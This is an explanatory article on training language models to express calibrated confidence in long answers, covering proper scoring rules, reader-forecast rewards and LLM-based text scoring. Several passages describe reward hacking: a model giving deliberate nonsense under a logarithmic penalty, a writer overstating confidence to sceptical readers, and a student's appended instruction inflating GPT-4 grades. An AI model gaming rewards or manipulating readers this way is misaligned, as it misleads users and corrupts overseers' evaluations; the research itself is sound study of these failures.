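# Training language models to write long answers that leave readers with calibrated beliefs

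## Confidence in a paragraph and how a forecast is scored

People ask large language models for whole paragraphs of explanation, biography and advice. Some statements in those paragraphs are false, and the wording often doesn't show which ones. Research on linguistic calibration aims to train models to express appropriate confidence in each statement ("I am certain that", "I estimate a 30% chance that"), so that people who read the text end up with accurate probabilities. The *writer* is the language model that produces the text. The *reader* is the person or model that reads it and then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Those probabilities are the reader's *forecast*.

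Band, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example of the problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, for factual accuracy and asked it for a paragraph about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns in addition to the car muffler. The paragraph correctly describes Maxim as an American inventor and credits him with the muffler, which was in the prompt. It also wrongly credits him with the Maxim machine gun and the nickname "the father of the machine gun". His father, Hiram Maxim, invented that gun in 1884, when the son was in his teens. The paragraph leaves out the silencer, which was the son's own contribution to firearms, and states its true and false claims with the same confidence.

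If the program had printed "60% confident" underneath, it would be unclear what the 60% referred to. If it is the probability that every claim is true, a single wrong date makes the whole paragraph false, and any long text will deserve a number near zero. If it is the share of claims that are true, a reader who wants to know who invented the machine gun gets the same 60% as one who wants to know Maxim's nationality. Band and colleagues point out that a long text has no single confidence or correctness, because it bears on many questions that a reader may later face. Confidence therefore has to be attached to individual claims. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each with its own decisiveness. In its example, an answer about Barack Obama states without hedging that he is an American politician,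 but puts "I think" before his birth year, 1961, and "I'm not sure" after it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* when stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the claims that carry a 70%, about 70% are true. The usual measure of departure from this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of claims that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

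ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the number of claims in all. Zero is best.

*Discrimination*, a different property, is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim carries more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

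An invented example shows how the two can differ. Four writers make the same twenty claims and differ only in the confidence they attach to them. Nine of the ten claims about well-documented matters are true, as are three of the ten about obscure matters, so overall accuracy is 60%.

| Writer | Confidence, well-documented claims (9 of 10 true) | Confidence, obscure claims (3 of 10 true) | ECE | AUROC |
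|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Inflated | 100% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The flat writer has a perfect ECE because it gives every claim 60% confidence and 60% of its claims are true. Yet a reader can't pick out its false claims any better than the assured writer's. The flat writer resembles a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain for the date, whatever the sky looks like. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are spread out instead of concentrated on a few outcomes.

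Real systems can also do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared several ways of getting a confidence out of a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gave the best AUROC, 0.72, but a very poor ECE of 0.36. A linear classifier on the model's internal state had an ECE of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance.

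### Proper scoring rules

Training needs a single score to optimize, and ECE is a poor choice because a writer can bring it to zero by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to the overall share of claims that are true. Statisticians solved a version of this problem for weather forecasters decades ago. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the solution to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition for such a score in 1956.

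Let S(P, y) be the penalty for issuing forecast P when the outcome turns out to be y, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The rule S is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, flip the sign and speak of a reward to maximise, which changes nothing of substance.

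Two strictly proper rules matter most here. For a claim that is either true (y = 1) or false (y = 0), with stated probability p:

- Brier score: (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln p if the claim is true, −ln(1 − p) if it is false

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim is 70% likely and is deciding what probability r to report. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which equals 0.21 + (r − 0.7)² and is therefore smallest at r = 0.7. Her expected logarithmic penalty is smallest where 0.7/r = 0.3/(1 − r), which also gives r = 0.7. The last column below shows an alternative, a linear penalty equal to one minus the probability she placed on what happened.

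| She says | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the linear penalty, the forecaster does best by claiming more certainty than she has. Gneiting and Raftery show the same problem for forecasts of continuous quantities, where the linear score encourages forecasters to put too much probability near the value they think most likely. They also describe a score that is proper but not strictly proper, which gives the forecaster one point when the answer she rated most likely comes true and nothing otherwise. She then earns the same whether she says 51%, 70% or 100%, so misstating her confidence within that range neither helps nor hurts her.

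Both scores extend to questions with several possible answers. The logarithmic penalty becomes −ln of the probability on the correct answer, and the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the answers. Band and colleagues put the Maxim prompt to a model they had trained to express uncertainty. It gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer, which is the correct answer, and 25% to "the machine gun" (an odd split, since the Maxim gun is a machine gun). A reader who adopted those probabilities would receive a logarithmic penalty of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and a Brier penalty of 0.875. That forecast is bad, but a reader who fully trusted the assured paragraph would have done worse, giving the machine gun 100% and the silencer 0%, for a Brier penalty of 2 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

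A proper score measures calibration and discrimination together. In Waghmare and Ziegel's decomposition, the expected penalty equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the accuracy of the claims given that confidence. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the accuracy of each such group of claims and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty measures how hard the forecasting problem is, regardless of the writer. For the twenty claims above, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

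| Writer | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured | 0.160 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Inflated | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.235 |

The graded writer clearly scores best, ahead of the flat writer, whose perfect ECE had put it first. The inflated writer ties with the flat one or does slightly better, because its useful sorting of claims makes up for its exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the flat writer beats the inflated one. The inflated writer gave 100% to a false claim, so its penalty is infinite, while the flat writer's is 0.67. All proper rules score the true probabilities best, but, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn, they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule means deciding which errors matter.

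### Training methods in outline

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on prompts paired with the answers it should learn to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Two reinforcement learning algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, and doesn't need a separate reward model.

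*Reward hacking* means earning reward without doing what the designer wanted. The KL penalty is one defence, since it keeps the model near familiar text, but a badly chosen reward can still lead to hacking. Consider a reward that gives a model one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty based on its stated confidence and whether the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues prove that with the Brier penalty, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. If that answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. With the logarithmic penalty, the model can sometimes do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average with honest confidence, whereas deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% earns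 exactly zero. By the same arithmetic, nonsense earns more whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. This happens even though the logarithmic score is proper, because the model chooses the claim on which its confidence is judged.

Leaving confidence out of the reward can also make calibration worse. Developers commonly train reasoning models with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on HotpotQA, its average expected calibration error (ECE) on six other datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

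### Early work on single answers

The term "linguistic calibration" comes from work on chatbots. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, asked whether the doubt or confidence in a chatbot's wording matched the chance that its reply was right. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook model built for small talk, and had people label each reply for correctness and for tone. The bot was right about 5% of the time and sounded sure of itself far more often than that. Their remedy had two parts. A small network, the calibrator, read the bot's internal state and predicted the probability that the reply was correct. A fine-tuned copy of the bot then rewrote the reply, with a control token (a special symbol in the input) setting how confident it should sound. Asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, the original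 bot had declared it a type of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile. The repaired one was not sure but thought it was a freshwater fish. (It is a bird.)

Among replies that sounded confident, the share that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the chatbot now hedged almost all its replies. Out of 3,793 test questions, confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, and replies that were both confident and correct fell from roughly 145 to 28. The hedging was appropriate for a chatbot that knew so few of the answers, but the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a model that is right most of the time. The calibrator's own ECE of 0.018 is not very impressive either, since a calibrator that gave every answer a 5% chance of being correct would have scored about as well.

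Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to state a confidence such as "61%" after each answer to an arithmetic question. The training label for each question was the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. They acknowledge that this is crude, since 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label because GPT-3 is bad at most two-digit multiplication. They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested it on other kinds.

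Lin and colleagues compared the trained GPT-3 with a flat forecaster, which gave every answer the same probability. On questions with several acceptable answers ("name any prime number below 208"), GPT-3 scored much better, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division, the two scored about the same, 0.155 against 0.153, and the flat forecaster was much better calibrated. So GPT-3 had learned something about its own reliability that carried over to new questions, but not always enough to beat a constant forecast. Lin and colleagues described reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as more principled, but chose supervised fine-tuning because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

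Neither method can be applied directly to the Maxim paragraph. Mielke and colleagues' method requires a single judgment of right or wrong for each reply, and its control token sets one tone for the whole reply, but the sentences about Maxim's nationality and the machine gun need different tones. Lin and colleagues' method requires questions that fall into types with a measurable success rate, and a fixed slot for the number after each answer. A paragraph has no such slot, and it is written before anyone asks the questions its claims answer. One option is to split the text into small claims and check each one separately. Band and colleagues instead give a reader the whole text, ask a question, and train on the score of the reader's forecast.

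## Defining calibration by what the reader comes to believe

A paragraph has no single confidence to check, so Band and colleagues check the beliefs of someone who has read it. Their running example is a doctor who asks a language model to write up a patient's case and later has to choose a treatment. They break the path from prompt to treatment into steps:

1. The user sends the writer an open-ended query q, such as a request for a clinical note.
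2. The writer, π, produces a text z. Language models sample their output, so z is a draw from a distribution, π(z | q).
3. Later the user faces a question x that the text bears on ("What is the correct diagnosis?"). She doesn't know its answer, y.
4. She applies her *reader function* f to the question and the text. The result, f(x, z), is her forecast, a probability for every possible answer. The probability it puts on a particular answer y is f(x, z)_y.
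5. She picks an action a, for instance the treatment with the lowest expected loss according to her forecast.
6. She suffers a loss L(a, y), which depends on what she did and what the answer really was.

The function f covers everything that happens between reading and forecasting, including how the doctor understands "probably", how much she trusts the machine, and what she already knew about the patient. The definition puts no restriction on f.

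Band and colleagues stop at step 4 rather than train the writer directly on the loss at step 6, which is what the user cares about. Real losses are hard to obtain, and a training procedure would have to trace each one back through the decision and the forecast to the text. Scoring a forecast requires only a question with a known answer, and question-answering datasets contain many of these.

### Three strengths of calibration

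Definition 2.1 in their paper calls a writer π *linguistically φ-calibrated* with respect to a reader f if and only if f is φ-calibrated on the joint distribution of questions, answers and texts, p(x, y, z). Here φ stands for one of three notions of calibration that researchers already use for classifiers. To apply any of them, we treat the question and the text together as the classifier's input, and the reader's forecast as its output.

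*Confidence calibration* is the weakest. Among all the forecasts whose favourite answer has probability β, that answer is right in a fraction β of cases:

Pr(Y = argmax_y f(x, z)_y | max_y f(x, z)_y = β) = β, for every β between 0 and 1.

*Classwise calibration* applies the same test to each possible answer separately, whether or not it is the favourite. Among the forecasts that give answer y a probability of β, y is right in a fraction β of cases:

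Pr(Y = y | f(x, z)_y = β) = β, for every answer y and every β.

*Distribution calibration* is the strongest. Among all the cases in which the reader ends up with exactly the forecast p, the answers occur with exactly the frequencies in p:

E[1_y | f(x, z) = p] = p, for every forecast p,

where 1_y is a list with a one in the place of the true answer and zeros elsewhere.

Confidence calibration, the weakest notion, can hold even when the reader is wrong about the probability of every answer except her top one. Suppose that after reading the notes, a doctor always believes there is a 60% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 10% of ringworm, but the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. Confidence calibration holds because eczema, her top diagnosis, is correct as often as she expects. But if the eczema cream fails, she will treat for psoriasis next, even though ringworm is three times as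 likely.

Classwise calibration would catch that mistake, but it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the notes produce three different forecasts about conditions A, B and C, each equally often:

| Forecast after reading (A, B, C) | True frequencies among those patients (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 20%, 40%, 40% |

The patients with a 30% forecast for condition A are in the first and third rows. A occurs in 40% of the patients in the first row and 20% of those in the third, which averages to 30%. The same holds for B and C, so the forecasts pass every classwise test. But a doctor who reads the first forecast will think A and B are equally likely, when A is twice as common as B among those patients.

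Distribution calibration rules this out, but it requires a lot of data because one needs enough cases of every forecast that occurs. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of distinct forecasts may grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, and an open question has as many possible answers as there are short strings of text. Band and colleagues' main measure, reader ECE, understandably tests only confidence calibration. It sorts forecasts by the probability of the favourite answer and ignores the rest.

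Linguistic calibration in this sense depends on both the writer and the reader. The same note can be calibrated for one doctor and miscalibrated for a colleague who interprets "I believe" differently. When the text contains a single claim, the definition reduces to the one Mielke and colleagues used for chatbots.

### The reward

For training, Band and colleagues use the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast:

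R(f(x, z), y) = log f(x, z)_y.

This is the logarithmic penalty with its sign flipped, so zero is the best possible reward and everything else is negative. (The version they ran in training has an extra term that keeps the forecast's probabilities summing to one.) Suppose that on a certain kind of question the writer's first guess is right 75% of the time and one particular alternative is right the other 25%. The average reward then depends on the forecast that its text produces in the reader:

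| Probability on first guess | Probability on alternative | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 75% | 25% | −0.56 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.65 |
| 99% | 1% | −1.16 |
| 100% | 0% | −2.30 |

The last row would be minus infinity, but Band and colleagues set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability of the true answer. The logarithm of 0.0001 is −9.21, and the writer receives that score a quarter of the time. The floor slightly distorts the incentive near certainty, though this hardly matters in practice. A writer that is right more than about 99.97% of the time scores slightly higher by claiming complete certainty than by stating its true accuracy.

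Two of the paper's sample paragraphs, both on biomedical questions, illustrate how the reward works. Asked about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, the trained writer gave 70% to HEXA, which is correct, and 30% to GAA. Asked which GTPases (a family of enzymes) a certain growth pathway needs, it gave 70% to the pathway's own protein complex, 20% to Rheb and 10% to the Rag GTPases, which are the correct answer. A reader who adopted these probabilities would earn the writer rewards of −0.36 and −2.30. A comparison model trained only for factual accuracy stated HEXA outright, for a reward of 0, but confidently named the wrong enzymes on the second question, for −9.21. The trained writer lost a little reward by hedging on the first question, but it lost much less than the comparison model on the second because it had given the correct answer 10%. Two paragraphs are too few to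 prove anything about either model.

That 10% also explains why the reward favours naming alternatives over declining to answer. A reader who relies on the text has no reason to give any probability to an answer it leaves out. If the text had said only "I don't know", the second reader would have had no candidate answers at all. Band and colleagues criticise models that abstain for this reason.

### What a calibrated forecast is good for

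Zhao and colleagues connect forecasts to decisions by asking what an imagined company can promise the many clinics that buy its predictor of skin disease. Each clinic has its own treatments and its own losses from mistakes, and the company knows neither.

Their answer is *decision calibration*. Fix a family of loss functions. For each loss L in the family there is a best decision rule, δ_L, which picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for the family if, for every loss L in it and every rule δ that is best for some loss in it,

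E[L(δ(forecast), ŷ)] = E[L(δ(forecast), y)].

On the left, ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast itself, so the clinic can compute that side before anything happens. On the right, y is the real outcome. The equation gives the clinic two things. The first, *accurate loss estimation*, is the equation itself applied to the clinic's own best rule: it knows in advance what its decisions will cost on average. The other is *no regret*, meaning that the clinic can't do better by borrowing the rule that suits some other loss in the family. The proof takes one line. For any such rule δ′,

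true loss of δ_L = imagined loss of δ_L ≤ imagined loss of δ′ = true loss of δ′.

Both equalities are decision calibration, and the inequality holds because δ_L was chosen to minimise the imagined loss.

Zhao and colleagues then prove that each of the three older notions is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of losses. Confidence calibration corresponds to a choice between answering and saying "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and β for "I don't know", where β can be any number between 0 and 1. If the most probable answer has probability c, the reader's expected loss from giving it is 1 − c, so she should answer when c is greater than 1 − β.

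The previous section described four invented writers who made the same twenty claims with different levels of confidence. If the penalty for "I don't know" is 0.35, their reader answers whenever her confidence is above 65%.

| Writer | What the reader does | Average loss she expects | Average loss she suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured (100% on everything) | Answers all 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Flat (60% on everything) | Declines all 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
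| Graded (90% and 30%) | Answers 10, declines 10 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Inflated (100% and 70%) | Answers all 20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The assured and inflated writers both lead the reader to answer questions she should have skipped and to expect a smaller loss than she gets. With the flat and graded writers, she estimates her loss accurately and has no regret, but she loses 50% more with the flat writer than with the graded one. The guarantee only compares different ways of using the same forecasts, so it doesn't show whether better forecasts were available. This is another reason to train on a proper score rather than ECE.

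The "I don't know" game is also a very narrow family of decisions, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all wrong answers alike, so confidence calibration gives no guarantee for a doctor who considers missing a melanoma far worse than missing eczema. Classwise calibration covers decisions about one condition at a time, with different losses for false alarms and misses. Only distribution calibration covers every loss. Zhao and colleagues proposed an intermediate notion for decision-makers who choose among a limited number of actions, with an algorithm that achieves it using a manageable amount of data. They tested it on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Band and colleagues' theorem uses only the three older notions.

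The guarantee also holds on average over a population, not for any single patient. It covers only decision rules based solely on the forecast. A doctor who has noticed that the model's notes are worse on rare diseases, and trusts them less in those cases, may well beat the "optimal" rule.

Band and colleagues acknowledge another gap between the training objective and the guarantee. If the writer reaches the maximum of the reward, distribution calibration follows, and the guarantee holds for every loss. But no writer reaches the maximum, and near it a proper scoring rule doesn't mathematically ensure even confidence calibration. Band and colleagues rely on experience with classifiers, where training on the logarithmic score usually gets close to calibration. That is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show that training produces a writer the guarantee applies to, so one has to measure the reader's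 calibration afterwards.

### Why a writer should ever say 75%

Hiram Percy Maxim invented the silencer, so the true distribution of answers to a question about what he invented for guns puts 100% on the silencer. Nearly every factual question likewise has one answer with a probability of 100%. Under a strictly proper score, the ideal writer in the formal argument therefore knows every answer and states it without hedging.

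Intermediate confidence arises because real writers have limited knowledge. Suppose a small model has only a faint trace of Maxim in its weights, and processes the question about him much as it does questions about a hundred other minor inventors. It can't distinguish the right guesses in this group from the wrong ones, so it has to word them all with the same confidence. If the first guess is right for 75 of the hundred, the table of average rewards above applies, and the model does best by expressing 75% confidence.

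The same reasoning works in general. Let s be everything the writer can distinguish about the question. Its average reward, given s, is

Σ_y P(y | s) log f(x, z)_y,

which is largest when the reader's forecast equals P(y | s), the frequency of each answer among the questions that look alike to the writer. Even then the average reward is below zero, because s leaves some uncertainty about the answer. The writer can raise its reward either by learning more, which makes s finer, or by wording what it already knows so that the forecast moves closer to P(y | s). Training on this reward pushes towards both.

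A writer that has memorised the answers to its training questions can tell each question apart, so the reward favours complete certainty on them. The writer may then sound just as certain about questions it has never seen. When a user comes to believe claims with 75% confidence, about 75% of those claims should be true on new questions, and calibration on the training set is only weak evidence that they will be.

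### Is the answer independent of the text?

Band and colleagues assume that, given the question, the answer is independent of the query and the text (Y ⊥ (Q, Z) | X). This is automatically true for trivia, because the question alone determines the answer.

The assumption fits the paper's clinical example less well. The question "What is the correct diagnosis of the patient?" is worded the same way for every patient, so the answer depends on the query, which identifies the patient. The assumption holds only if x includes everything that identifies the case.

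Reading can still help someone guess the answer under this independence assumption, because p(y | x) in the paper's notation describes the facts, not what anybody believes about them. A clinical note adds nothing to a complete specification of the case, but a doctor can still learn a good deal from it because she doesn't know everything the specification implies. The 75% in the inventor example is a third quantity, a frequency across many questions.

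The decision guarantee depends very little on the assumption that the outcome y is independent of the text z given the question x. The proof applies Zhao and colleagues' theorem to the question and text as a pair, which gives a guarantee about outcomes distributed as p(y | x, z). Band and colleagues use independence only in the last step, to replace p(y | x, z) with p(y | x). Without the assumption, the guarantee still holds for outcomes distributed as p(y | x, z).

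The reward causes a problem if the text can change the outcome it predicts. For example, if a patient reads a note predicting that she will stop taking her medicine, the note may discourage her and so make itself true. The writer would then earn reward for making people's behaviour easier to predict, as well as for predicting it accurately. This can't happen with the settled facts that Band and colleagues worked with, but anyone who extends the method to forecasts about people's behaviour would have to deal with it.

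### The score applies to the forecast and not to the words

The score for a weather forecast applies to the probability the forecaster announces, but here it applies to the probabilities a reader forms from the writer's words. A proper scoring rule therefore gives the writer the best expected score when the reader ends up with the probabilities the writer believes. The words that achieve this don't have to be honest if taken literally.

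On a question with two possible answers, a sceptical reader might move every stated probability halfway to 50%, taking "90%" as 70% and "100%" as 75%.

| Chance that the writer's answer is right | What it states | What the reader believes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | "70%" | 60% | −0.63 |
| 70% | "90%" | 70% | −0.61 |
| 90% | "90%" | 70% | −0.44 |
| 90% | "100%" | 75% | −0.40 |

The honest statement scores worse than overstating in both pairs. In the first pair, overstating leaves the reader with exactly the right belief, so the writer is calibrated with respect to her by Definition 2.1. In the second pair, no statement brings her to 90%. Claiming certainty brings her closest, but the writer still scores below the −0.33 it would get from a reader who took "90%" literally. The usual theorem about proper scores assumes that the forecaster can report any probability, whereas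 a writer is limited to the forecasts that some text would produce in its reader.

Real people seem to discount in roughly this way. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take up advice from an AI system, then adjusted the system's displayed confidence to suit that model of behavior. Across four tasks involving images, text and tables, with hundreds of participants, they found that showing the advice as more confident than it was could improve people's final predictions, even when the original confidence was well calibrated. This is direct evidence that the most truthful display and the most useful one can differ, although they call the work an initial exploration, and it tested a displayed confidence level rather than hedged prose.

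It is debatable whether a writer should overstate claims for sceptical readers. If the goal is accurate belief, this seems no worse than speaking loudly to someone hard of hearing. But texts get passed around, and a trusting colleague who reads the sceptic's copy will put 90% on claims that deserve 70%. Readers who discover that a model exaggerates will also presumably discount its claims further, so the next round of training would reward more exaggeration. The problem is probably small in Band and colleagues' experiments, because much of their writer's hedging consists of plain percentages and they told readers to set aside their own knowledge. It is more serious for phrases such as "fairly confident". Band and colleagues suggest that later work could fit such phrases to particular groups of users, which would make calibration depend on the reader by design.

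### Textual scoring rules and the model that reads

A separate line of research has a stricter goal, which is a score under which the writer does best by submitting the honest text itself. It also uses a language model to turn the text into a numerical report that a proper scoring rule can handle. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) presents such a score for grading students' reviews of one another's homework, with the instructor's review treated as the truth.

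The procedure has a language model condense the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. The model then reads the instructor's review of each submission and records whether the instructor agrees or disagrees with each point. The prior probability for a point is the share of submissions where the instructor agrees with it. The model reads the student's review in the same way, with "not mentioned" as a third option, and a proper scoring rule scores the student's record against the instructor's. If the student doesn't mention a point or says "I don't know", that counts as reporting the prior.

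*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the V-shaped rule that serves as the building block. Suppose 20% of homework submissions justify their induction step. A student reviewing a submission who says the step is justified earns 1 if the instructor agrees and 0.375 if not. A student who says it isn't justified earns 0.625 if the instructor agrees and 0 if not. Saying nothing earns 0.5. A student who guesses without reading the homework averages 0.5 whichever way he guesses, while one who has read it does better by reporting what he found.

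Wu and Hartline prove two theorems about this scheme. Under the first, the honest review earns the highest expected score if the language model reads perfectly and the student, on each point, either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the prior. The second allows the model to misread in any way, even under deliberate manipulation, but covers only a student who hasn't looked at the homework. However the model reads his text, the resulting report is fixed and the truth is drawn from the prior. Under a proper scoring rule, no fixed report then has a higher expected score than the prior. Wu and Hartline say it is unclear whether honesty is still best for a student who has read the homework when the model misreads.

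The score depends heavily on the quality of the reading model. With GPT-4, one version of Wu and Hartline's score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the instructor's marks in each of two algorithms classes (1 would mean an identical ordering of students). With the weaker GPT-3.5 and the same prompts, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.11, which they attribute to poor summaries. They also asked GPT-4 for a grade directly. In the algorithms classes, these grades matched the instructor's marks better than their score did, but a student could raise his grade by appending an instruction to be slightly more generous. That added between 0.10 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

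A third theorem, which Lu and colleagues state and credit to Wu and Hartline, doesn't require the model to read perfectly. The model must still read the instructor's reviews correctly but may misread a student's, so long as it gets each point wrong less than half the time. Under this condition, which Lu and colleagues call non-inverting, honesty is still the student's best strategy. The result also holds when the summary is bad, but the score may then depend on points that nobody cares about. Lu and colleagues address this by fitting the rule to the instructor's marks while keeping it proper. The fitted rule's correlation with those marks was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the plain average of V-shaped scores.

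The non-inverting theorem doesn't extend to hedged paragraphs. Lu and colleagues mention graded reports, such as "the base case is likely correct", which a model might read as 70%. But the theorem, like the one that assumes perfect reading, covers only students who know or don't know. The sceptical reader above is a counterexample to extending it to graded confidence. She never inverts a statement, because anything above 50% stays above 50% in her mind, yet overstatement is still the best policy when she is the reader. For graded confidence, the model has to get the degree right as well as the direction.

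The most recent work in this line no longer tries to elicit probabilities and aims only for scores that are hard to game. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, describe their scores as distinct from proper scoring rules and estimate *mutual information*, roughly how much knowing one text tells you about another. Their best metric splits a reference text into single statements, asks a language model whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracts the support it finds for statements from an unrelated reference. Rewriting a text without adding information can't increase its true mutual information with the reference. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, such rewriting can't raise the score by more than 2ε on average. This error bound must also hold for manipulated texts, and Xu and colleagues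 acknowledge that ε may be large for texts unlike any the model handles well.

In their tests this metric resisted all 30 manipulations they tried. When four language models graded the same texts directly, their grades agreed better with human ratings, but between 18 and 26 of the manipulations raised those grades. One manipulation, especially relevant to calibration, rewrote every claim in its strongest possible form. All four models gave the exaggerated versions significantly higher grades on all three collections of peer reviews and on one of the two question-answering sets.

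So a reward based on a model's rating of a text's quality would probably train a writer to sound sure of itself. If the model instead makes a forecast that is scored against the true answer, exaggeration lowers the writer's reward whenever the model trusts it and forecasts wrongly. Band and colleagues' approach has this advantage. It also doesn't assume that the model interprets the text correctly, because it defines calibration by the forecasts each reader actually makes. But calibration for one reader doesn't imply calibration for another. A writer trained against a model could learn wording that the model interprets well and people don't. Xu and colleagues' tests can't establish how likely that is, because they used manipulations fixed in advance, whereas a writer in training keeps trying new wordings and repeats the ones that score well.

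## How Band and colleagues trained a model on reader forecasts

Band and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. They first fine-tuned it to write paragraphs with confidence statements in them, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the paragraphs so that a reader's forecasts would score better. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with known answers. They split the questions at random among the stages of the work:

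| Number of questions | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Examples for prompts |
| 10,000 | Fine-tuning the writer (summary distillation) |
| 20,000 | Training the surrogate reader |
| 40,000 | Reinforcement learning |
| 1,000 | Tracking the reward during reinforcement learning |
| 1,000 | Choosing the final version of the writer |

One question can illustrate the whole procedure: in which classic book does a boy hide in a barrel of apples on a ship? The answer is *Treasure Island*. This question was in the test set, so the writer never trained on it. The writer's final paragraph is real, but the intermediate steps below are invented.

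### From a question to a request

Anthropic's Claude 2 turned each question into an open-ended request. In the example, the writer must produce a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The writer receives only this request, and the question and its answer are kept for scoring.

Each trivia request reveals nearly all of the question, including which fact the reader will have to forecast. This makes training efficient, because almost every paragraph addresses its question, but the writer practices hedging only the claim that the request asks for. In Band and colleagues' running example, by contrast, a doctor asks for a clinical note and only later faces a decision, so her request doesn't reveal which fact will matter to her.

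### Summary distillation

Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing behaviour more common, so it works here only if the model already writes confidence statements sometimes. A base model rarely writes "I estimate a 75% chance" in a paragraph about a novel. Summary distillation, which has three steps, trains it to write such statements.

1. Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs in response to the same request. Its prompt contains eight sample requests with good answers, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked against Wikipedia. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7, so the paragraphs differ. Suppose six of them name *Treasure Island*, one names *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and one names *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
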